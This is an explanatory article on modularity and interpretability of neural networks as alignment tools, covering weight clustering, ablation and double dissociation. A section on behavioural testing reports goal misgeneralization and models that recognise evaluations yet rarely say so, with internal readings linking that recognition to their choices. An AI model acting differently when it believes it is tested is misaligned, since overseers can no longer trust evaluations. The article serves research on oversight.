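# Modularity and interpretability of neural networks as approaches to AI alignment

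## Why a trained network has no obvious parts

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. A network is modular to the extent that it has parts, called modules, that a person can study, use or remove largely independently of the rest. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can work out what it computes and how. Both properties interest researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because a system would be easier to check and correct if people understood its parts.

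Programmers who write a payroll system decide what each part is for and can usually explain it afterwards. Nobody makes those decisions for a neural network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

### What a network consists of

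A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its input. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer, W the table of its weights, b a list of constants and f the fixed function, the layer computes

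h = f(Wx + b)

and h is the layer's list of activations. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

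Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, units called heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so the calculation at the word "it" can use the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, using neurons like those described above. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for each position, so later layers receive a blend of everything computed so far.

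A neural network is built from neurons, attention heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that these are poor units for explaining how it works. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons, and a language model's representations may be spread over several layers. Gradient descent does not obviously prevent this, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. A tidy network and a tangled one that give the same outputs have the same loss.

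### Why good behaviour leaves the aim open

The inside of a network is hard to read, and watching its behaviour instead can mislead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reward to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

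The intended objective is "collect the coin", and the behavioural objective, the one the agent appears to pursue, is "move right". Both objectives lead to the same actions on the training levels, so no number of tests on those levels could have distinguished them.

Tests on different CoinRun levels did distinguish seeking the coin from moving right, which is a fair point in favour of behavioural testing. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels also greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But developers have to think of a coincidence in the training data before they can break it, which is much harder for an assistant trained on a large share of everything people have written than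 for a game with one coin and one direction. Even in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell "move right" from "move towards the wall at the end". They also found that the component that chose the agent's actions and the component that estimated its future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it doubtful that the agent had a single aim.

Recent language models pose a difficulty that the CoinRun agent did not, because they often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A tester who relied on a model's own remarks would therefore have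 missed most of the times it recognised a test.

Anthropic has since looked for the same thing inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The figure also depends on how a second model interpreted the readings. Still, the readings provide evidence that transcripts alone could not.

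### Simon's rooms and Fodor's modules

The hope of finding parts in a complicated system is much older than modern AI. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) made it precise with the idea of a nearly decomposable system. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

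Simon describes the building with a table of numbers, r_ij, which give the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference in temperature. With the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

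That second property is attractive for studying a network with billions of weights because it would let researchers replace the details of a part with a short summary. Simon wrote that near decomposability is a strong condition, which vanishingly few conceivable systems meet, and fewer still as ε shrinks. He nevertheless thought such systems were common in nature, and explained why with a parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds his watches from stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a piece is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

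Simon mostly wrote of "subsystems", but Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, counts modularity among the ideas in Simon's paper. It is doubtful how far Simon's watchmaker parable applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once and keeps its partial progress between steps, so it doesn't need subassemblies that hold together on their own. If trained networks are modular, it is probably for some other reason.

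The philosopher Jerry Fodor, author of *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), popularized the word "module" in the study of the mind. He listed nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter, and required a module to have most of them to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) identifies informational encapsulation as the most important, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because that knowledge does not reach the visual system.

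Fodor held that the systems behind perception and language were modular, but that those behind reasoning and belief formation were not. Later writers have disputed both claims. The second is troubling for alignment because, if networks resembled minds as Fodor pictured them, researchers could cleanly isolate the parts that recognise edges or parse sentences, but not planning or the pursuit of goals.

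### Switching parts off

Brain injuries supplied some of the evidence for mental modules. A person with a small lesion may lose the ability to recognise faces, or to see motion, but remain otherwise normal. Researchers can damage a neural network deliberately through ablation, which means disabling a part, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what gets worse.

Suppose a network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and two unrelated tasks: to output a + b and c − d. Between input and output it has two neurons, which for simplicity pass on their totals unchanged. The first neuron could compute a + b and the second c − d, each feeding its own output. Alternatively, the first could compute (a + b) + (c − d) and the second (a + b) − (c − d). Half the sum of the two activations then gives a + b, and half their difference gives c − d. The two networks produce the same outputs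 for every possible input, but they respond differently to ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero. With the inputs 1, 2, 9 and 4, the correct outputs are 3 and 5. Ablating the first neuron changes them to 0 and 5 in the first network, and to −1 and 1 in the second.

| Neuron set to zero | Outputs of the first network | Outputs of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
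| First neuron | 0 and 5 | −1 and 1 |
| Second neuron | 3 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

Each ablation destroys only one task in the first network but both tasks in the second. The intact networks behave identically, so no behavioural test could have told them apart. The second network still contains the sum and the difference as combinations of its two neurons, and someone who knew which combination to remove could delete either task without harming the other. So failing to find separable neurons does not prove that a network has no separable parts. Much of interpretability research is a search for such combinations.

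Ablation can mislead in other ways. If a neuron is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers input unlike anything in training, and they can fail for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often substitute the neuron's average activation. When two parts do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both will look useless. If removing a part does stop the network from doing a task, this shows only that the task depends on that part, just as a computer playing chess depends on its power cable. It doesn't show that the part performs the task.

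### Separable parts and readable ones

Modularity and interpretability often go together, and it is easy to treat them as one thing. Each can occur without the other.

CoinRun again provides an example of a separable part that nobody can interpret. Filan's Berkeley thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, examined networks trained on the game's reward function. Such a network is about as separable as a part can be, because it takes in a scene from the game and outputs a predicted reward, and an engineer could plug it into a larger system or remove it. The networks had low error on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted reward in unfamiliar situations. Interpretability tools showed that the networks did not adequately represent the features that mattered, but did not make clear what they were computing instead. Fodor's modules are similarly opaque, because a listener grasps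 the meaning of a sentence without access to the steps that led from sound to meaning.

In the reverse case, a system is easy to describe but has no natural parts. One example is a neuron with nine inputs, each either 0 or 1, that weights them all equally and switches on when five or more are 1. It can be described completely as taking a majority vote, but that vote does not divide into smaller votes. Suppose the inputs are split into three groups of three, with two 1s in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. Two of the three groups have a majority of 1s, but only four of the nine inputs are 1, so the neuron stays off. Because all the connections are equally strong, no grouping of the inputs is more natural than any other.

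Researchers have also worked out how some networks compute and found parts they would not have looked for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do this by ordinary addition with carrying. The network instead learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, or equivalently as angles around a circle. It had no part that does the carrying, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

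Modularity is thus better seen as an aid to interpretation than a form of it. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* describes it as seemingly necessary for understanding a network as a multi-step program, because people can study such a program one piece at a time only if the pieces work independently enough to make sense alone.

### Finding parts or training for them

Researchers have followed two strategies. The more common is to take a network trained purely for performance and look for parts in it afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering and divide it into three steps: decomposing the network, proposing what each component does, and testing the proposal. When a test fails, either the proposal was wrong or the network was divided in the wrong places, and it can be hard to tell which. The strategy's great advantage is that it applies to the models people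 already use. However, those models may not have parts worth finding, and searching a large model takes a lot of resources.

The alternative is to train the network so that it has parts from the start. Developers can allow only a few neurons to be active at a time, or push most of the weights to zero. They can also build each layer out of many small subnetworks and use only some of them for each input. In one method, brain-inspired modular training, researchers assign every neuron a position in space and encourage connections between neighbours, which tends to bring neurons that work together closer to each other.

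According to the same review, many attempts by early 2025 to make activations interpretable during training had produced networks that could not match the performance of ordinary ones, and in which unrelated features still shared neurons. A company that wants the most capable model has little reason to use these methods. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished network, is a possible compromise, since it avoids training a new network from scratch and may still make the existing one easier to separate into parts.

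## Modules as clusters of strongly connected neurons

In Simon's building, the rooms appear as blocks of large numbers in a table of heat flows. A trained network's weights form a similar table, so the most direct way to look for modules is to search the weights for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to other groups. A network's structural modularity is the degree to which it has such groups. Measuring it requires no data and no guess about what any neuron does.

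### Scoring a division

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents networks as graphs, sets of points joined by edges. Each neuron, input and output is a point. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if the weight between them is not zero, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight, so 2 and −2 count alike. The graph omits the constants that each neuron adds to its total.

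Write A_ij for the strength of the edge between neurons i and j. The degree d_i of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Let W(X) be the total strength of the edges that lead out of X. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it. Without the division by volume, the best-scoring split would often separate one weakly connected neuron from all the others.

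Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged as two chains that each run from an input through a hidden neuron to an output. Connections within a chain have strength 1, and four connections of strength 0.1 cross between the chains. Each chain's two internal connections count once at each end, and the cross connections add 0.4, so each chain has a volume of 4 + 0.4 = 4.4. The n-cut is 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4, or about 0.18. If the cross connections also have strength 1, each chain has a volume of 8, half of it from cross connections, and the n-cut rises to 1.0.

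The n-cut can also be interpreted using a random walk, in which a walker moves from neuron to neuron and picks each edge with a probability proportional to its strength. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that the n-cut of a two-way division is the chance of stepping out of one group when in it, plus the same chance for the other group. In the example, the walker leaves a chain on about 9% of steps when the cross connections are weak and on 50% when they are strong. Some definitions halve the sum, but the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and Filan and colleagues do not.

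Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that few edges between groups are not enough, and that a good division has fewer than chance would produce. If m is the total strength of all edges, then placing them at random while keeping every degree the same would put an expected strength of d_i d_j/2m between neurons i and j. Newman's Q adds up the difference between actual and expected strength over all pairs in the same group:

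Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − d_i d_j/2m)

In the example with weak cross connections, 91% of the edge strength lies inside the chains, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so Q is 0.41. With strong cross connections, both figures are 50% and Q is zero, the same as for an undivided network. A search for the highest Q can therefore leave a network undivided, whereas a method set to produce twelve groups will divide any network into twelve.

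A large random graph can be divided in so many ways that some divisions will have a positive Q by chance. The formula for Q also includes expected edges between neurons in the same layer, which a layered network cannot have. Neither measure is very informative without a comparison with suitable random networks.

### Spectral clustering

Six neurons can form two groups in only 31 ways, but a network with a thousand neurons has far too many divisions to try. Finding the one with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. Give every neuron i a number f_i, and add up A_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all the edges. The total is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If the numbers could take only two suitably chosen values, one for each group, the total would be proportional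 to the n-cut. Spectral clustering lets them take any value, which makes the problem standard linear algebra. It has four steps:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a table D, and compute the graph Laplacian L = D − A and its normalized form D⁻¹L.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the normalized table with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks.
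3. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, which places strongly connected neurons close together.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

For the two chains with weak cross connections, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number for every neuron. The second-smallest is 0.18, which equals the n-cut, and its eigenvector has +1 for every neuron in one chain and −1 for every neuron in the other. K-means can then easily separate the chains. When all connections have strength 1, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 1 and has four independent eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors don't single out the chains.

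Von Luxburg warns that the result is not guaranteed to be good. On certain ladder-shaped graphs, a closely related algorithm cuts lengthwise through many rungs, although a cut across the ladder would break only two edges. A high n-cut may therefore mean that a network has no good clusters, or that the algorithm missed them.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues applied this method to small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained the networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). After 20 passes through the data, they pruned the networks over another 20 passes until 90% of the weights were zero. They included pruning because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things.

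The researchers split every network into twelve clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. A shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, so a trained network cannot have a lower n-cut merely because it has a few large weights and many small ones. They also trained some networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, or an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the loss.

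| Pruned network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Two different digits, to be added | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Two copies of one digit class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, small convolutional network | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
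| Photographs (CIFAR-10), larger convolutional network | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 simple networks trained without a penalty on the weights had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. The effect is reliable but modest. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. For pruned digit networks with dropout, this share was 70%, compared with 77% for the shuffled copies. These clusters are therefore much less separate than the rooms in Simon's example.

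It is less clear why clusters form. Filan and colleagues hypothesised that they form when parts of a task need no information from each other, and tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image has two narrow digits side by side. In one version the digits are independent and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum, so a network could read each half separately before combining them. In the control version both halves show the same digit, which is the answer. The researchers also made both versions with clothing images. Networks trained on independent halves were more clusterable than all their shuffles in 20 of 20 measurements, against 13 of 20 for the controls. However, the clothing networks with independent halves had higher n-cuts than their controls, so the support is only partial. Another experiment counted against the related idea that clusters specialise in different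 kinds of input. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone, rather than below both.

Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels could not learn the labels, and were no more clustered than their shuffles. Ten networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 such images memorised them, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffles. The first result rules out the idea that gradient descent produces clusters whether or not the network learns anything. The second makes it harder to interpret clusters as sensible subtasks, since random labels have none.

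The largest networks in the study were six published models from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself. The n-cut was 5% lower than the shuffled average for VGG-16, but only about 1% lower for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3.

### Where the effect did not appear

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Filan and colleagues used each filter's output channel as a point in the graph. After pruning, none of 40 small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. Of 25 larger ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one was before pruning and nine were after, and all nine had been trained with dropout. The results also depended on the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of twelve, none of 40 simple pruned networks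 was more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

Penalties on the weights had erratic effects. Under an L1 penalty, the shuffled copies were far more clustered than the trained networks, probably because shuffling left small groups nearly disconnected from the rest. The researchers occasionally found such groups in trained networks with an L2 penalty (based on squared weights), and retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. That was reasonable, but it means somebody had to check the clusters before trusting a low n-cut.

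An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four clusters, 320 shuffles and only simple layered networks. It clearly failed to show consistent clustering in networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout. Of ten such networks, one was more clustered than all its shuffles and five were less clustered than all of theirs. The paper described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The 2021 version added convolutional and ImageNet models, moved the CIFAR-10 tests to a convolutional network, and left the ablation experiments to a separate paper. It also mostly replaced "modular" with "clusterable", a more precise word for a property of the weights alone.

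The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, praised the design of the 2021 experiments but noted that the strongest results came from pruned networks, and that pruning is not common practice. It also suggested that pruning might be close to clustering by definition. A reply on behalf of the researchers pointed to expander graphs, which have few edges but no good cuts, though they lack the layers of a neural network. The comparison with shuffled networks answers the objection better, because a shuffled copy is just as sparse as the original. The researchers also ran a test in which they shuffled only the non-zero weights, keeping the connections that remained after pruning. The trained networks they examined still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled copies, so the values of the remaining weights also contributed to the clustering.

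### One function, many graphs

A deeper problem is that networks with identical behaviour can have very different graphs. Many networks use ReLU, the function that turns negative totals into zero. For these networks, *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines a rescaling that multiplies a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The changes to the neuron's activation and to its influence per unit of activation cancel out, so the network's output stays the same.

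In the six-neuron example, every connection has strength 1 and the n-cut is 1.0. Suppose the hidden neurons use ReLU, and we multiply one hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, then do the reverse to the other. The network still computes exactly the same function, but the first hidden neuron now forms a tight cluster with the two inputs, and the second forms one with the two outputs. Only 0.4 of each cluster's volume of 40.4 leads outside, so the n-cut falls to 0.02. By this measure, a completely interconnected network has become almost perfectly modular.

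Filan and colleagues knew of this problem and used weight normalization to counter it. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and constant summed to 2. In the example, with constants of zero, this restores every weight to 1 and the n-cut to 1.0. But they normalized only when training rewarded low n-cuts, because such training could otherwise lower the n-cut just by rescaling. Their main measurements used the trained weights without normalization.

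Comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself does not remove the difficulty. Rescaling changes all of a neuron's incoming weights together, and shuffling scatters them, so a rescaled network could have a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions without functioning in a more modular way. There is little reason to think that ordinary training produces such a pattern, since a low n-cut does not improve the training objective. Still, it is safer to normalize both networks when comparing two that use ReLU. The symmetry does not hold for every activation function. *Flat oceans* (2026) confirms that the same rescaling changes the output of a network that uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

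Normalization does not correct for connections that cancel out. Suppose two neurons in one cluster always have equal activations, and a neuron in another cluster receives them with weights of 5 and −5. Their joint effect is zero, but the graph has two strong edges between the clusters. The graph is also built from the weights alone, without data, so it includes a neuron's large outgoing weights at full strength even if the neuron is inactive on every realistic input. Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, acknowledges that clusters are useful only if they matter to what the network does, which has to be checked with other tests, such as ablation.

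### Graphs built from behaviour, and graphs of transformers

One reply is to build the graph from what happens when the network runs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) replaces neurons with features, and weights with the average influence of each feature on those in the next layer. It then looks for modules using a score similar to Q, which the paper calls a first proof of concept. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, also grouped neurons by behaviour and, like Filan and colleagues, found that dropout strongly increases modularity. The dropout result is more credible because two such different measures agree. But clusters based on how neurons respond to the input had little in common with clusters based on how they affect the output, so using data is not enough to determine which clusters are the right ones.

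A clear cluster is also not necessarily useful. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped blocks of weights in Llama language models by the skills they seemed to support. Fine-tuning the blocks associated with a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random blocks. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a training loss that promotes clusters, and reports that the clusters in ordinary networks are highly enmeshed.

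The best recent evidence for clusters in weights comes from transformers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores how well the directions one component writes to match the directions a later component reads from. If W is the writing component's weight matrix and R is the reading component's, the score is the norm of RW divided by the product of the norms of R and W. Rotating the coordinates inside an attention head changes its weights but not its effect or this score. Nearly half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small, an early language model, scored well above the level expected from random orientation, so that baseline was too weak for choosing which connections to keep. Wang instead kept the 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections that scored unusually high for their type and distance.

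An algorithm that searches for a high Q divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads known to copy earlier text. Disabling it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to repeat a random sequence, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched in size and layer. Disabling only the five known heads removed 60.8%, so grouping heads by their weights found relevant heads that tests of single heads had missed. Wang picked this community because its function was already known, and did not test the other four this way.

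## Modules as functions that can be switched off separately

One would want to know what else GPT-2 small could still do with Wang's community of 30 attention heads disabled before calling that community a copying module. If disabling the heads also ruined the model's grammar, they would be important but not specialized. It would also help to find other heads whose removal ruins grammar but leaves copying intact.

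A network is functionally modular to the degree that different tasks rely on different parts of it. The standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms task A but not task B, and disabling part B harms task B but not task A. Half of this pattern is not enough, because task A may be harder, in which case damage anywhere in the network would impair it first. In the earlier example of a network that outputs a + b and c − d, the version with one neuron per task shows a perfect double dissociation, while the version with mixed neurons shows none.

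### What a double dissociation proves

The idea comes from the study of brain injuries. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a patient who could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". Another patient could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists inferred that the brain has one module for stored words and another for spelling rules.

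That inference can fail even when both patterns are real. Suppose one task gets steadily worse with damage, while another holds up well at first and then collapses. A lightly damaged system will be better at the second task and a heavily damaged one better at the first, although both tasks use the same machinery. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a simulated reading network to raise a different problem. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. But random damage to either pathway could cause either deficit, so someone who examined enough damaged copies could pick two that looked like proof of separate modules.

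Bullinaria considers the disagreement with Plaut mostly terminological, and argues that sufficiently large networks without modules usually produce only single dissociations. But global damage to such a network can produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general method for discovering the mind's modules.

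Unlike neurologists, researchers who study artificial networks can choose the damage, repeat it and compare it with random damage of the same size. They lose part of this advantage if they search through many possible lesions for the pair that dissociates best, as in several of the methods below.

### Clusters that do not specialize

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether clusters of strongly connected neurons are also functional modules by building such clusters into neural networks. Each network had two clusters of 25 neurons, and each cluster received one handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even. Ideally, each cluster would recognise its own digit and receive only one bit of information about the other digit.

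The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. For this design, Newman's Q equals (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), so its maximum is 0.5. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to one in nine possible connections, or about 70, which can carry much more than one bit. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Ablation showed the same trend as a measure based on reading digits from each module's activations and another based on correlations between activations.

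Specialization was stronger when the two digits were unrelated and when neurons or connections were scarce. If the same holds for larger networks, those with spare capacity may specialize less. However, *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* describes networks that solved the whole task inside one module when connections were cut too aggressively. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing weights into clusters lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

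Evidence is mixed on whether clusters that form by themselves act as separate functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied spectral clustering to ordinary image classifiers and divided each cluster by layer. They disabled one of these groups at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Every type of network had more highly important groups than chance would produce, but the typical group was often unremarkable. In a network trained on small photographs, clustering the whole network by its weights gave groups with an average importance score of 0.68, where 1 means no difference from random groups.

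Hod and colleagues also checked whether disabling a group harmed some image classes more than others. On average, disabling a group spread the damage more evenly across classes than disabling a random group did, whereas class-specific modules would have concentrated it. But a single artificial image could often excite a whole group unusually strongly, so the group's neurons probably respond to related visual features. Many classes share features such as edges and textures, so classes may have been the wrong tasks to test.

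Another approach ignores the connections and groups neurons that do similar things. Lange et al. measured similarity in four ways. Two input-based measures capture whether two neurons' activations vary together and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same changes in an image. Two output-based measures capture whether the neurons influence the same outputs and whether one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation. The two types of measure already grouped neurons differently in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced the disagreement only slightly, so it comes largely from the measures rather than from what the networks learned.

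The same experiments explain why dropout raises modularity scores. Dropout makes neurons into near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can fill in when the original is switched off. The copies form a clear cluster, but disabling one may change very little.

Similarity can also miss what ablation detects. In the example with a + b and c − d, suppose the four inputs vary independently and equally, and the loss is the squared error. All four measures then give the two mixed neurons a similarity of zero, the same as for the two separate neurons, even though disabling either mixed neuron impairs performance on both tasks.

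### An operation learned twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights and gave each weight an on/off switch. They then trained the switches so that the network performed one subtask with as few weights as possible. The weights left on make up the module for that subtask. Inverting the switches removes the module and keeps all the other weights.

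The researchers wanted to know whether networks use different weights for different operations, and the same weights when one operation occurs twice. Networks trained to add and multiply used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in their middle layers. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They used a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps and has a memory.

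| Weights removed | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those used for a + b | 20% correct | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those used for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a strong double dissociation between two copies of the same function. The networks had learned addition twice, even though the feed-forward network received only one pair of numbers at a time and could have used the same weights for both. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks cannot easily route data from different places into a shared part. A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts, but those parts may do the same thing, as they do here, and someone who understood one adder would still have to find the other.

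The method also found weights that mattered for single classes in networks trained on photographs. Removing the weights used only for airplanes made the network label airplanes as birds or ships, which are also often photographed against blue backgrounds. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues' negative result, since two classes can share a neuron but rely on different weights into it.

Choosing which of many thousands of weights to delete is arguably itself a form of training, and could create an ability instead of finding one. On/off switches reduce this risk because they cannot rescale a weight. The inverted masks are better evidence than the masks themselves, because the weights that remained after one adder was removed had not been selected to perform the other sum, yet still did so almost perfectly.

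### Modules that are not sets of neurons

A module could also consist of combinations of neurons, as in the example with mixed neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such modules directly. They multiply a layer's list of activations, h, by a square table of numbers, M, and divide the result into three blocks:

Mh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

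Block z_A is meant to serve task A, z_B to serve task B, and z_rest holds everything else. To ablate task A, they set z_A to zero and use the inverse of M to turn the result back into ordinary activations. The definition of modularity depends on which tables they allow:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so the modules are separate sets of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the axes and preserves all lengths and angles, so the modules are perpendicular sets of directions.
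- An invertible map is any linear map that can be undone, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. The modules need not be perpendicular.

Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is invertible, so each level includes the ones before it. We can illustrate the difference by writing s for a + b and t for c − d.

| What the two neurons compute | Simplest map that separates s from t |
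|---|---|
| s and t | Permutation |
| s + t and s − t | Orthogonal: rotate the axes by 45 degrees |
| s and s + t | Invertible: subtract the first activation from the second |

For recurrent networks, which feed their activations back at every time step, the researchers train M together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone and one that must do the same for task B from z_B alone. They then run the whole network on new trials with one block set to zero at every step. The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative.

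In one experiment, ten networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, and a cue for which to report. The intact networks were 87% accurate on both. Ablating the motion block reduced accuracy to 51% for motion and 84% for colour, and ablating the colour block reduced it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion. These averages give a score of about 0.28. The maximum is only about 0.37, because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy.

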